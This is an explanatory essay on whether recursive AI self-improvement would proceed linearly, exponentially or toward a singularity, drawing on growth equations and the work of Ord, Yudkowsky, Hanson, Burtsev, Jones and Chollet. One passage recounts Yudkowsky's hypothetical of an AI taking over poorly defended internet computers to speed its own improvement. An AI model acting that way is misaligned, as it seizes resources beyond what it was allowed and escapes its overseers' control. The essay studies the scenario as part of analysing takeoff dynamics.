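2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

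After ten doublings, the researchers think 1,024 times as fast, and less than two days of the four years remain. All later doublings have to fit into that time.

This result assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each took 50% more than the last, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, adding up to eight years. If each took twice as much as the last, every doubling would last two years and there would be no singularity. Chip research has become harder, and factories also need money and time, which faster thinking alone cannot supply.

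Chalmers combined this "speed explosion" with gains in intelligence, imagining each generation as twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the one before. Ten generations would make the machines about 2.6 times as intelligent in just under four years. Without the gain in speed, the same improvement would take 20 years. Because each generation would take half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit within four years, and the 10% gains would carry intelligence past every finite level in that time.

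Generation times can approach zero without adding up to a finite total. If they are 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on (2 divided by the number of the round), they start as Solomonoff's do. But ten rounds take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15 and a million take 29, and the total grows without limit. This qualifies Eth and Davidson's answer on training time. Making each training run somewhat shorter than the last can speed up progress, but it leads to a singularity only if the lengths of all the development cycles, training included, add up to a finite total.

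Continuous improvement can also be super-exponential without a singularity, as under dA/dt = A log A. Ord suggests this equation might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Going from 2 to any higher level A takes log(log A) − log(log 2) years. This time grows very slowly as A rises but has no upper limit, so A never reaches infinity. The table compares this equation with Solomonoff's loop.

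| Years | Speed in Solomonoff's loop, starting at 1 | A under dA/dt = A log A, starting at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 168 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.1 million |
| 3.5 | 8 | 9.3 billion |
| 3.75 | 16 | 6.3 trillion |
| 4 | infinite | 27 quadrillion |

The path without a singularity is far ahead of Solomonoff's until the last few billionths of a second of year four. No physical process could complete Solomonoff's remaining doublings in that time, so in practice the path without a singularity would stay ahead.

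Ord makes the same point with an even more lopsided pair of loops. In one, the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ of a year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, but it never reaches infinity at a finite date. In the other, the generation times are 1/n^1.01, which shrink very slightly faster, and round n adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100 years, but is still only about 70 after 50 years. Ord's theorem helps correct forecasts that progress will become infinite, but it is much less useful for judging how dramatic the next few years might be.

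### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Some loops are quick, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools. But this software is a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, so gains from it alone would soon run out. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Burtsev also finds that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits how quickly gains can amplify.

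If each round improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth becomes super-exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An invented example shows how much progress the second and third phases could bring. Each round improves capability by 50%. The first round takes a year, and each later one takes 25% less time than the last. If rounds could be arbitrarily short, infinitely many would fit into four years, and capability would become infinite. If no round can take less than a month, capability is about 130 times its starting level after four years and about 17,000 times after five. The minimum prevents a singularity, but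 after the fourth year capability still grows about 130-fold every year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, the fourth phase would begin during the sixth year.

A forecaster watching only the second phase could easily mistake it for the approach to a singularity, because growth rates would be rising as the continuous equations predict. To predict the third phase, the forecaster would also need to know how long each round took and how much shorter it could get. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for training.

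Ord lists several limits on how far the explosion could go. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. A civilisation confined to one solar system has only the energy of a single star. The best possible silicon chip may fall well short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may leave out skills that nobody has written down. An explosion could also stall before reaching any of these limits because of flaws in the AI system that started it.

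Data, chips or the type of algorithm could stop improvement far below the limits of intelligence itself, so an intelligence explosion may end well short of perfect rationality. Explosions that begin with different systems could also level off at different degrees of intelligence.

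## Why might a linear path be unstable?

On a linear path, AI improves by equal amounts in equal times on some measure, rather than slowing down or accelerating. Writers who call this path unstable may mean any of three things. The first is that it would require a coincidence, because AI's help with research must exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. The second is that a small disturbance, such as one lucky discovery, may grow until improvement accelerates or slows down. The third is that the balance may drift as AI improves, even if it starts out exact.

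A ball on a table shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. The ball stays put only if the table is perfectly level, which takes a coincidence. On a level table, a light nudge moves the ball a little way and it stops again, so the disturbance does not grow. But if one leg slowly sinks into the floor, the ball eventually rolls off. A linear path behaves much like this ball, so the arguments from coincidence and drift have some force, but the argument from disturbances mostly fails.

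### The keyhole argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 essay "Hard Takeoff" that a linear path would require a coincidence. He wrote the essay during an online dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, which later became the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

The essay starts from two long records of progress. Natural selection acted on our ancestors' brains with roughly constant strength, and they improved at a linear or somewhat accelerating pace. Human brains then hardly changed while they built up shared knowledge, which grew roughly exponentially or faster. In both cases, the improver stayed much the same. An AI that redesigns AI also changes the improver, so its gains can produce further gains, like interest on a bond that is reinvested instead of spent.

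Yudkowsky expected a self-improvement loop either to "peter out rapidly" or to "go FOOM", his slang for an explosion. Passing through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole" would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, through every change of hardware and every new insight. Chips had improved exponentially while their human designers thought at a constant speed, and he thought it would be very odd if progress stayed exponential once the improving computers did the designing.

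The same essay by Yudkowsky denied that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, because real progress comes with jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, which the self-improvement loop would magnify. A reader objected that anyone who cannot predict the path should admit to not knowing what will happen. On the reader's view, Yudkowsky had no grounds for calling a smooth path unlikely, or for allowing a takeoff of an hour or a day but not one of six months.

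Yudkowsky replied that these are separate problems. Predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is hard, but astronomers can estimate the size of the "keyhole", the small region of space it must pass through to hit Earth. He compared a pace of progress that people can follow to a temperature that people can live in. Both seem normal to us, but most of the universe is far colder or far hotter.

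The chance of a linear path also depends on how widely the possible values of the exponent p are spread. If an analyst thinks p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance that it lies within 0.01 of 1 is 1%. If measurements had narrowed the range to between 0.95 and 1.05, that chance would be 20%. The reader also pointed out that AI does not start from a random place. People do the early work on it, perhaps for many years. Even a very capable AI would need them for a while to build its parts, so the first stretch of the path is tied to human timescales.

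Another commenter thought the dichotomy was false because the constant m in Yudkowsky's equation for reinvested interest, dy/dt = my, can take any value, so growth can occur at any rate between slow and fast. This is true, but m sets only the pace. The equation already gives y an exponent of exactly 1, and if there is a coincidence, it is in the value of that exponent.

Hanson answered in the book's chapter "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". During the dot-com boom, start-ups often forecast sales that would stay low for a while and then shoot up. Hanson imagined a company defending such a forecast with a survey of many models of demand. In almost all the models, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. A million-dollar investment loses most of its value under the slow models and earns billions under the fast ones. The company concludes that it is a great investment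 even if the chance of a fast model being right is only 0.1%.

Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions. Fast growth may occur in half of the models in an abstract space and still be rare in the world. Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AI designs would not take off, but replied that Microsoft and Google did, so no universal law of diminishing returns can rule out such growth.

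Hanson's point weakens the case for an explosion more than it helps the case for a linear path, because most failed start-ups fizzled, and a fizzle is also a departure from the linear path. His reading of economic history supports a linear path better. He sees long periods of fairly steady exponential growth separated by three sudden jumps in the growth rate, so he expected future growth to jump as well instead of accelerating continuously.

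Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether history can settle the matter. Hanson wanted forecasters to use only theories that had already worked on familiar cases with plenty of data. Yudkowsky answered that familiar cases often fit several theories equally well. Moore's law could describe how chips improve with time, with money spent, or with the amount of thought designers put in. These descriptions are hard to tell apart while designers think at a constant speed, but they lead to different forecasts once the designers are AIs running on those chips.

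Yudkowsky asked Hanson what would have happened if the computers of 1970 could already have run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson cited his own growth model with computer-based workers. Yudkowsky objected that the model treated Moore's law as an outside input and left out minds faster than human ones. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, because a linear trend from a period when people did all the research is weak evidence about a loop in which AI does it. The loop could still follow a linear path, but we can't tell from the old data whether it will.

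### Knife edges in growth economics

Economists have had a similar argument since the 1960s, which they call the linearity critique. A model produces steady exponential growth only if some quantity X in it has linear, or proportional, returns, so that dX/dt equals a constant times X. If the exponent on X is slightly below 1, growth in these models eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, growth explodes. Critics therefore object that such models depend on a knife-edge condition, an exponent of exactly 1.

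In a survey of growth models, Jones turns the critique into a test of whether doubling X, with people's behaviour held fixed, also doubles the yearly gain in X. The table gives his answers for four quantities that economists have used as X.

| What accumulates | Does doubling it double the yearly gain? |
|---|---|
| Machines and buildings | No. An exponent of about one third means a rise of only 26% |
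| A person's skills | Probably not. Ten hours of study a week may add the same amount whatever the person already knows |
| Ideas | Little intuition or evidence suggests so |
| Population | Roughly. Twice as many people have about twice as many children |

In a self-improvement loop where AI supplies all the research labour, doubling efficiency exactly doubles the yearly gain only if λ equals β. Duplicated effort determines λ and the supply of easy ideas determines β, so there is no evident reason for them to be equal.

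Jones suggests that economists look for a reason for the balance rather than discard models with a knife edge. The United States grew at a fairly steady exponential rate for 125 years, and any theory that reproduces this record needs an exponent very close to 1 somewhere. Older theories that seem free of the problem simply assume that technology improves by a constant percentage. Jones prefers to place the exponent near 1 in population growth, where the reason for it seems most natural.

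The economist Jakub Growiec took this defence further. In *Beyond the Linearity Critique* (2005, published in a journal in 2007), he argues that every model of steady exponential growth requires a knife-edge condition, so critics cannot reject one such model for having that condition and keep another. But he also concludes that steady growth paths are fragile and sensitive to the smallest changes in their parameters.

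Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, calls a condition knife-edge if arbitrarily small changes can break it. He proves that a model needs at least one such condition to follow any smooth pattern chosen in advance. This includes arithmetic growth, which is a linear path in the strict sense, and the logistic curve, which biologists use successfully for animal populations that approach the limit of their environment.

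A linear path requires an exponent of exactly 1, but that alone doesn't make it unbelievable, since logistic curves also require an exact value. Biologists expect a population to stay close to a logistic curve for as long as anyone watches it. We should likewise take a claim that AI progress is linear to mean that progress stays close to linear for as long as we observe it. Growiec adds that no data could ever rule out a small enough departure from an exponent of 1, so neither side can win an argument about the exact value. It is more useful to ask what happens to a nearly balanced loop, and how different the outcomes are on either side of balance.

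### What lies on either side

A simple equation shows the possible outcomes:

dx/dt = 1 + cx

Here x is capability, starting at 0, and t is time in years. The 1 is the progress that researchers would make each year at the starting level. Each unit of capability changes the speed of progress by c, which is the speedup from AI's help minus the slowdown from research getting harder. If the two are equal, c is 0 and the path is linear.

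| Years | x if c = −0.1 | x if c = 0 | x if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 20 | 64 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 40 | 536 |

Progress is linear only if c is exactly 0. If c is −0.1, progress stops at x = 10, where the difficulty of research cancels the whole yearly gain. If c is 0.1, growth becomes exponential.

Whether real loops have such a border depends on what x measures. Suppose x is the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, A. The power law dA/dt = kA^p then becomes:

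dx/dt = kA^(p−1) = ke^((p−1)x)

The speed is constant only if p is 1. For small x and k = 1, the right-hand side is approximately 1 + (p − 1)x, so p − 1 corresponds to c. Compared with this approximation, the full equation gives less slowdown when p is below 1 and more acceleration when p is above 1. With p = 0.9, x reaches 11 after 20 years and 24 after a century, and it keeps growing without limit. With p = 1.1, x becomes infinite at the end of year ten.

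A path that is linear in A itself requires p = 0, but it is much less sensitive to small changes in p. Starting from A = 1 with k = 1, a loop with p = −0.1 reaches 17 after 20 years, one with p = 0 reaches 21, and one with p = 0.1 reaches 26. After 100 years, they reach 72, 101 and 150. All three grow without limit, and none becomes infinite in finite time. So within the power-law family, the dramatic form of the coincidence argument applies to exponential growth in efficiency, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

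Other small changes can disrupt even the path at p = 0. Growiec proves that for any model with unbounded growth, there are very similar models that hit a ceiling and others that reach infinity at a finite date. Adding or subtracting a tiny multiple of A² can produce such models. Suppose A starts at 0 and gains exactly 1 a year. If we add 0.0001A² to the yearly gain, A is only 20.3 after 20 years, but it reaches infinity in year 158. If we subtract the same term, A is 19.7 after 20 years and never passes 100.

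The theorem guarantees that such a term exists mathematically, but nothing in AI research need correspond to it. A more ordinary change, AI systems joining the research staff, could also make a linear path exponential. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that a fixed human staff produces a linear path in efficiency. If AI systems then join in numbers proportional to efficiency, and each unit of efficiency adds a tenth as much labour as the people supply, the equation becomes dA/dt = 1 + 0.1A, shown in the right-hand column of the table. The path looks straight at first, while people do most of the work, but becomes exponential as the AI share grows. Linear progress during the years of human research could therefore end simply because AI had begun to contribute.

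### Does a small lead grow?

A linear path is not unstable in the usual sense, because a small disturbance does not grow over time. Suppose capability x follows the equation dx/dt = 1 + cx, and a lucky discovery puts a developer one unit ahead. If c is 0, the path is linear, and twenty years later the developer is still exactly one unit ahead and improving at the same rate as before. Over the same period, the lead would shrink to 0.14 units if c were −0.1 and grow to 7.4 units if c were 0.1.

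The same test applies to whether one developer pulls away from another. In the power law, the percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1), so a developer with a higher A grows at a higher percentage rate only if p is above 1. The table follows two developers, both with k = 1, one starting at A = 1.1 and the other at A = 1.

| p | Lead at the start | Lead after 4 years | Lead after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
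| 0 | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 17% | 171% |

At p = 0 the leader stays 0.1 units ahead, which matters less as both improve. At p = 1.1 the leader is 2.7 times as capable as its rival after nine years, and its capability reaches infinity first. Yet in all four rows the second developer stays about five weeks behind, because both follow the same equation and the second reaches each level the leader reached after the same delay. Above p = 1, a developer makes more and more progress in five weeks.

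The comparison assumes that the developers have equal resources and learn nothing from each other. It also treats improvement as continuous. Burtsev models what happens when a discovery takes time to pass through training and testing before it helps with further research. He measures capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become. For a small amount of extra capability, ξ, his equation is:

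dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vgξ(t − τ)

The speed of progress is v. The first term on the right represents the slowdown when a developer gets ahead and faces harder problems, and σ is the rate at which the problems get harder. The second term represents feedback from the extra capability the developer had τ years ago, which now speeds up its research, and g is the strength of this feedback after losses in testing and integration. Burtsev's reproduction number is g divided by σ. The disturbance dies away if this number is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. At exactly 1, some of the disturbance persists without growing.

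If there is no delay and g and σ are constant, Burtsev's full model reduces to the power law with p − 1 = g − σ. A reproduction number of 1 is then equivalent to p = 1, which gives a straight line on his logarithmic scale.

The delay doesn't change this threshold, but it limits how fast a disturbance can grow. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2, and that without any feedback a disturbance would shrink by 63% a year. If improvements fed back immediately, the disturbance would double every 3.5 years. With a delay of half a year, it would double every 5.5 years. Making all research ten times as fast would cut the doubling time to 2.3 years. No increase in research speed could bring it below 1.9 years, because each trip round the loop takes at least half a year and multiplies the disturbance by at most 1.2, so doubling takes almost four trips. Lowering that limit would require a shorter delay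 or stronger feedback.

Burtsev concludes that a loop just above the threshold may be hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration at first.

When companies learn from each other, their combined gains can grow while the gap between them shrinks. In the earlier example of two such companies, suppose only one makes a discovery, worth one unit. The next round brings it 0.8 units and its rival 0.3, and the round after that brings them 0.73 and 0.48. Their total gain per round rises from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21, while the gap between their gains falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. An industry can therefore accelerate without a widening gap between its companies.

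### A balance that moves

Even if the loop is exactly balanced now, it can change, and the effects of small changes add up. Suppose p is exactly 1 today and rises steadily to 1.2 while efficiency improves 22,000-fold. The percentage growth rate would end up 2.7 times as high as it started. If p fell steadily to 0.8 instead, the growth rate would drop to 37% of its starting value. Nothing in the power law pushes p back towards 1.

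In Burtsev's model, two opposing effects make the reproduction number drift. As AI becomes more capable, a larger share of its improvements survive testing and make it into a successor. He assumes this share starts at one half and rises towards 1, which strengthens the feedback. But research also gets harder near the limit at x = 1, which weakens it, so the reproduction number can rise for a while and then fall.

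He runs the model with four strengths of feedback and compares them with a case without feedback. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, arrives at x = 0.5. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning far better performance on the same kind of test, arrives at x = 0.8. The two columns for the reproduction number follow from his formulas.

| Scenario | Feedback if every improvement survived | Reproduction number today | At its peak | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
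|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates rest on assumed values and are not forecasts. Burtsev chose 24 years for the case without feedback because surveys of experts put AGI around 2050, and he assumed a delay of half a year. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how fast research gets harder as it nears a limit, so he picked values that produce different kinds of path. The rows can still be compared. Feedback that never comes near the threshold brings ASI forward by 22 years. Stronger feedback shortens the wait between AGI and ASI far more than the wait for AGI, because its effects accumulate along the way.

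In the middle row, the reproduction number starts below 1, passes 1 at about x = 0.11 and falls below it again at about x = 0.30, so the loop is exactly balanced only at those two points. Even so, if we ignore the delay, the speed of progress stays within 9% of its starting value all the way to AGI. For almost 13 years, an observer would see a nearly straight line on Burtsev's scale. The line then bends, and by x = 0.8 progress has slowed to about 36% of its original speed.

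This counts against the strictest version of Yudkowsky's argument, since a path can stay nearly straight for years without anything staying in exact balance. But the result depends on a convenient choice of feedback strength, which was 3. Again ignoring the delay, a strength of 6 would more than triple the speed by the time of AGI, and a strength of 0.5 would reduce it by more than two thirds. Drifts in opposite directions can cancel for a time, but only by coincidence.

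Real drift may also be much less smooth than in these formulas. Jones sees no reason why research productivity should change steadily as ideas accumulate. One discovery may solve many old puzzles, as he thought the decoding of the human genome might. A field may stall without warning. Travel time from New York to San Francisco, for example, fell for generations and then stopped falling.

In a scenario from Yudkowsky's essay, an AI system running on a thousand processors is improving so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then suddenly gains far more computing power, by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or renting a bigger cluster. Yudkowsky suggests that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but the fifty years of work would then take five. He also argues that each later improvement would run on far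 more hardware and so lead to more improvements than it would have before, much as adding uranium can push a nuclear pile past its critical point.

The uranium comparison does not hold in Burtsev's basic model. Extra computing power speeds up the brake and the feedback equally, so the reproduction number stays the same. On his logarithmic scale, a balanced loop would follow a steeper but still straight line. Extra computing power would raise the reproduction number only if it also changed the loop itself, for example by letting developers test and use more of what their AI systems propose. This seems plausible where a shortage of chips for experiments limits research, so Yudkowsky's conclusion may be right in practice, even though more hardware does not guarantee it.

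The balance can also move for reasons outside any one developer. Burtsev compares three ways of organising the industry, all starting from the middle row of the earlier table.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay in years | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories, little exchange | 1 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open exchange between developers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
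| Competing blocs, uneven exchange | 1.2 | 1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

In the closed arrangement, the leader's own reproduction number is exactly 1 and the other laboratories' are below 1. In the open arrangement, every developer's number is below 1, and total effort is a fifth lower and the delay longer than in the closed one, yet the step from AGI to ASI is the shortest of the three arrangements. These numbers are also illustrative, and several change at once, so the table cannot isolate the effect of openness. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact values. A company whose own loop is balanced or fading could still speed up because its rivals began to publish more, and slow down again if they stopped.

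## What could keep improvement close to linear?

Improvement can stay close to linear even if AI's help doesn't exactly offset the growing difficulty of research. The path may bend so slowly that nobody notices for years, or some force may pull it back whenever it strays from the line. Only such a force gives us a reason to expect the line to continue. One way to check for it is to ask whether, if a lucky discovery put progress ahead of the line, the lead would then shrink.

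Most of the possible mechanisms produce exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Only a few produce linear growth in capability itself.

### Slow departure

In the power law dA/dt = kA^p, the percentage growth rate is kA^(p−1). A thousandfold rise in A almost exactly doubles that rate if p is 1.1 (1,000^0.1 ≈ 2) and halves it if p is 0.9. The table shows three loops that all start with efficiency doubling once a year.

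| Years | Doublings if p = 0.9 | Doublings if p = 1 | Doublings if p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 10 | 17 |

After three years, the loops on either side differ from the balanced one by only about a third of a doubling, which ordinary measurement error could hide. The same arithmetic applies near a linear path in A itself. If p is 0.1 instead of 0, A must rise a thousandfold for the yearly gain to double.

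The departure is slow relative to capability, but it may not be slow in years. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown between threefold and tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a loop with p = 1.1 completes its thousandfold rise in a little over two years, and the solution to its equation reaches infinity about two years after that. At threefold a year, each stage takes about four and a half years.

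This mechanism does not shrink a lead, so it can explain why past progress looked steady but gives little reason to expect steady progress in future. It also limits what a short record can show about acceleration. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving systems, warns that gains over a few generations do not establish sustained acceleration, even when the systems are getting better at making improvements.

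### Steady growth from rising inputs

Jones's model contains a correcting force if research effort comes from outside the loop and keeps growing. In the model, technology (A) grows at a rate of δL^λ/A^β, where L is the number of researchers. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and L rises by 10% a year. The extra researchers raise the growth rate by about 6% of its value each year (0.6 × 10%). If technology is growing by 12% a year, the increasing difficulty of research lowers the growth rate by the same 6% (0.5 × 12%), so growth stays at 12%.

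If technology grows by 20% a year instead, research gets harder too quickly for the new researchers to compensate, and growth slows. At 6% a year, the new researchers more than compensate for the added difficulty, and growth speeds up.

| Years | Growth rate, starting at 20% | Starting at 12% | Starting at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| 10 | 15.4% | 12% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 13.6% | 12% | 9.2% |
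| 40 | 12.5% | 12% | 11.0% |

Economists call the 12% path a balanced growth path. Steady growth of this kind doesn't require an exact exponent, so the knife-edge argument doesn't apply to it. Growth would settle at 15% with β = 0.4 and at 10% with β = 0.6. Each path is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a different slope.

A lucky discovery that doubled technology overnight would make the remaining research harder, so growth would drop to 8.5% and then recover. The lead, measured in doublings, would halve in about 13 years. It would shrink faster if research effort grew faster, halving in under two years if effort doubled every year.

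A lasting improvement in how research is done permanently raises the level of technology, but only temporarily raises its growth rate. Suppose coding assistants double every researcher's output once. Growth jumps from 12% to 18%, falls to about 13% after 20 years and eventually returns to 12%. Technology ends up 2.3 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. A burst of AI-assisted progress could therefore be followed by a return to the old pace.

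A balanced path can exist even if nearby paths don't converge to it. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) shows that a model related to Jones's has exactly one balanced path under economically sensible conditions, and treats behaviour away from that path as a separate question. In Jones's equation, nearby paths do converge to the balanced path, but only while the inputs keep growing.

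Growth can stay fairly steady for half a century while depending on sources that may not last. Jones (2021) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that US growth has run well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years because people became better educated, the economy made better use of its resources, and a rising share of effort went into research. Schooling and the share of people in research cannot rise forever, so growth could slow markedly.

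The inputs to AI research have been growing far faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company with 5,000 employees that doubled its staff every year would need more than 5 billion employees after 20 years.

If research effort stopped growing in the example above, the line on a logarithmic scale would flatten, and the 12% growth rate would halve in about 17 years. In a field with the same β whose efficiency had been tripling every year, the growth rate would halve in under two years.

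### When AI supplies the researchers

AI labour could replace the missing people, but its growth would depend on how fast research is going. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. In Jones's model, population growth does not depend on the pace of research. When efficiency gains supply the researchers, faster progress also makes research labour grow faster, which offsets some or all of the extra difficulty that would otherwise slow progress back down.

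If chips grow by 10% a year and AI does all the research, then L = CA and efficiency grows at the rate δC^λ/A^(β−λ). The strength of the correction falls from β to β − λ. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, growth settles at 40% a year, compared with 8% with human researchers. At 40%, chip growth raises the growth rate by 4% of its value each year (0.4 × 10%), and the remaining difficulty lowers it by the same amount (0.1 × 40%).

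The growth rate takes a long time to reach its new steady level. Starting from 8%, it rises to only 14% after 20 years and 22% after 40. Someone who watched it rise for decades might wrongly expect an explosion.

With λ = 0.6, the return to research, λ/β, is above 1, so the correction changes sign and growth keeps rising even if the supply of chips is fixed. Rising inputs can therefore keep a fully automated loop steady only if the return is below 1. Forethought argued in 2025 that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which in this model suggests a return above 1. If that is right, the correction that kept progress steady under human researchers would no longer do so once AI replaced them.

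### A bottleneck that grows at its own pace

A scarce input that grows steadily can also keep progress linear. Burtsev adds a limit of this kind, computing power, to his model. More capable systems need more of it to run, and he assumes for illustration that ASI needs 100 times as much as AGI. The computing power that data centres can supply grows by about 28% a year.

If there is only just enough computing power for AGI when it arrives, the supply takes about 18 years to grow a hundredfold. ASI that anyone can deploy therefore takes about 18 years to arrive, even if researchers finish the software in six months. Meanwhile, deployed capability rises linearly on Burtsev's scale, because each equal step on that scale multiplies the required computing power by the same factor.

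When hardware limits progress, a lucky software discovery produces no lasting lead, because the improved system has to wait for hardware. But the limit cannot speed up progress that falls behind. It also has no effect while hardware is plentiful. If data centres could supply eight times what AGI needs, they would meet the software's needs throughout Burtsev's middle scenario, in which ASI follows AGI by about 12 years.

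Two kinds of feedback could overcome the limit. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power a given capability needs, and AI revenue can pay for faster construction. Linear improvement is most plausible where the input depends on something AI cannot easily speed up, such as building power stations.

### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, used the history of science as his model for self-improvement. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he argued that science progresses linearly even though the number of scientists and their computing power grow exponentially. In his judgement, physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years. Each discovery gives later researchers better tools, but the most valuable discoveries tend to come first, and he thought this cancelled out the gains from better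 tools and growing resources.

Chollet supported this with a simulation of a new field containing 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required. Researchers arrive one at a time, all with the same amount of effort available, and each picks the most valuable combination of remaining discoveries they can complete. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, but these figures fit an exponential poorly, since the first drop is 61% and the second is 21%.

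In Chollet's model, progress is linear if resources grow by about the same factor as the impact of each unit of resources falls. Jones's equation offers a reason the two factors could match without another coincidence. If difficulty depends on how much a field has already discovered, extra researchers speed up progress only until difficulty rises enough to offset them. Chollet's total "impact" would then behave like the logarithm of Jones's level of technology and rise linearly for a wide range of exponents.

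Chollet reports that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. These figures allow a rough test of Jones's model. With constant exponents, the model implies that progress on the logarithmic scale should have become about 3.3 times as fast. Chollet saw no such change, but he relied on a general impression of impact, which is a weak basis for detecting one.

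He concluded that the progress of a self-improving AI with fixed resources would slow towards zero, and that only exponentially growing computing power could keep it linear. He allowed that progress might look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet extended the argument to self-improving systems in general. He held that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and opposing reactions stop them from growing exponentially in practice, and that civilisation already improves its intelligence at a roughly linear pace. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

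Yudkowsky's simplest objection is that world economic output has grown exponentially, so people must keep finding ways around the bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that no complex system compounds, but it doesn't show that science has sped up, because the same history can be described as exponential growth in output or as linear progress on a logarithmic scale. The population also grew, so economic growth is weak evidence about a self-improvement loop with fixed inputs.

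He largely accepts that scientific progress has recently been linear, and blames human institutions and brains. Every new scientist has to learn the field from the beginning, whereas AI systems can copy what they know. He suggests that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress would still speed up, though perhaps only 50-fold. Treated as a return to extra labour, that guess corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. Whether this would be enough for acceleration depends on β, and the history of science done by humans is not enough to determine β for AI.

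*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and saved them from repeating what others had done. Progress accelerates when such changes outweigh the extra work. So Chollet's claim that research gets harder is well supported, but linear progress also requires research capacity to grow at a steady rate, and AI may change that rate.

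### A minimum generation time

The loop may also have a minimum generation time, a limit on how short each round of improvement can get. Toby Ord's 2026 paper for Forethought shows that once rounds reach this limit, capability itself grows linearly if each round adds a fixed amount, and exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage.

Suppose every round of improvement adds 10 points of capability. The first takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time, but none can take less than three months. Progress speeds up for about four years, then continues at 40 points a year. If every round added 10% instead, capability would end up growing by 46% a year.

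A minimum generation time limits how often gains arrive, but not how large they are. If better systems made each gain 10% larger than the last, capability would grow exponentially even with rounds of equal length. If that percentage kept rising, growth would be super-exponential. If later gains are fixed, a lucky discovery that adds 20 points keeps a system 20 points ahead of where it would have been, but if later gains increase with capability, the lead grows. The minimum therefore delays a departure from linear growth without correcting it, like the feedback delay in Burtsev's model.

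The minimum length of a round of self-improvement depends on the steps it cannot skip. If a round took four weeks of programming, six of experiments, eight of training and two of testing, instant programming would cut it from 20 weeks to 16, and any further reduction would have to come from the other steps. A company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. It can also speed up experiments by using small models, though these may miss effects that appear only at full scale.

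*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that work requiring physical manipulation, such as making better AI chips, cannot be sped up without limit and will dampen self-improvement. Experiments on living things or large machines are also limited by how quickly the organism or machine responds.

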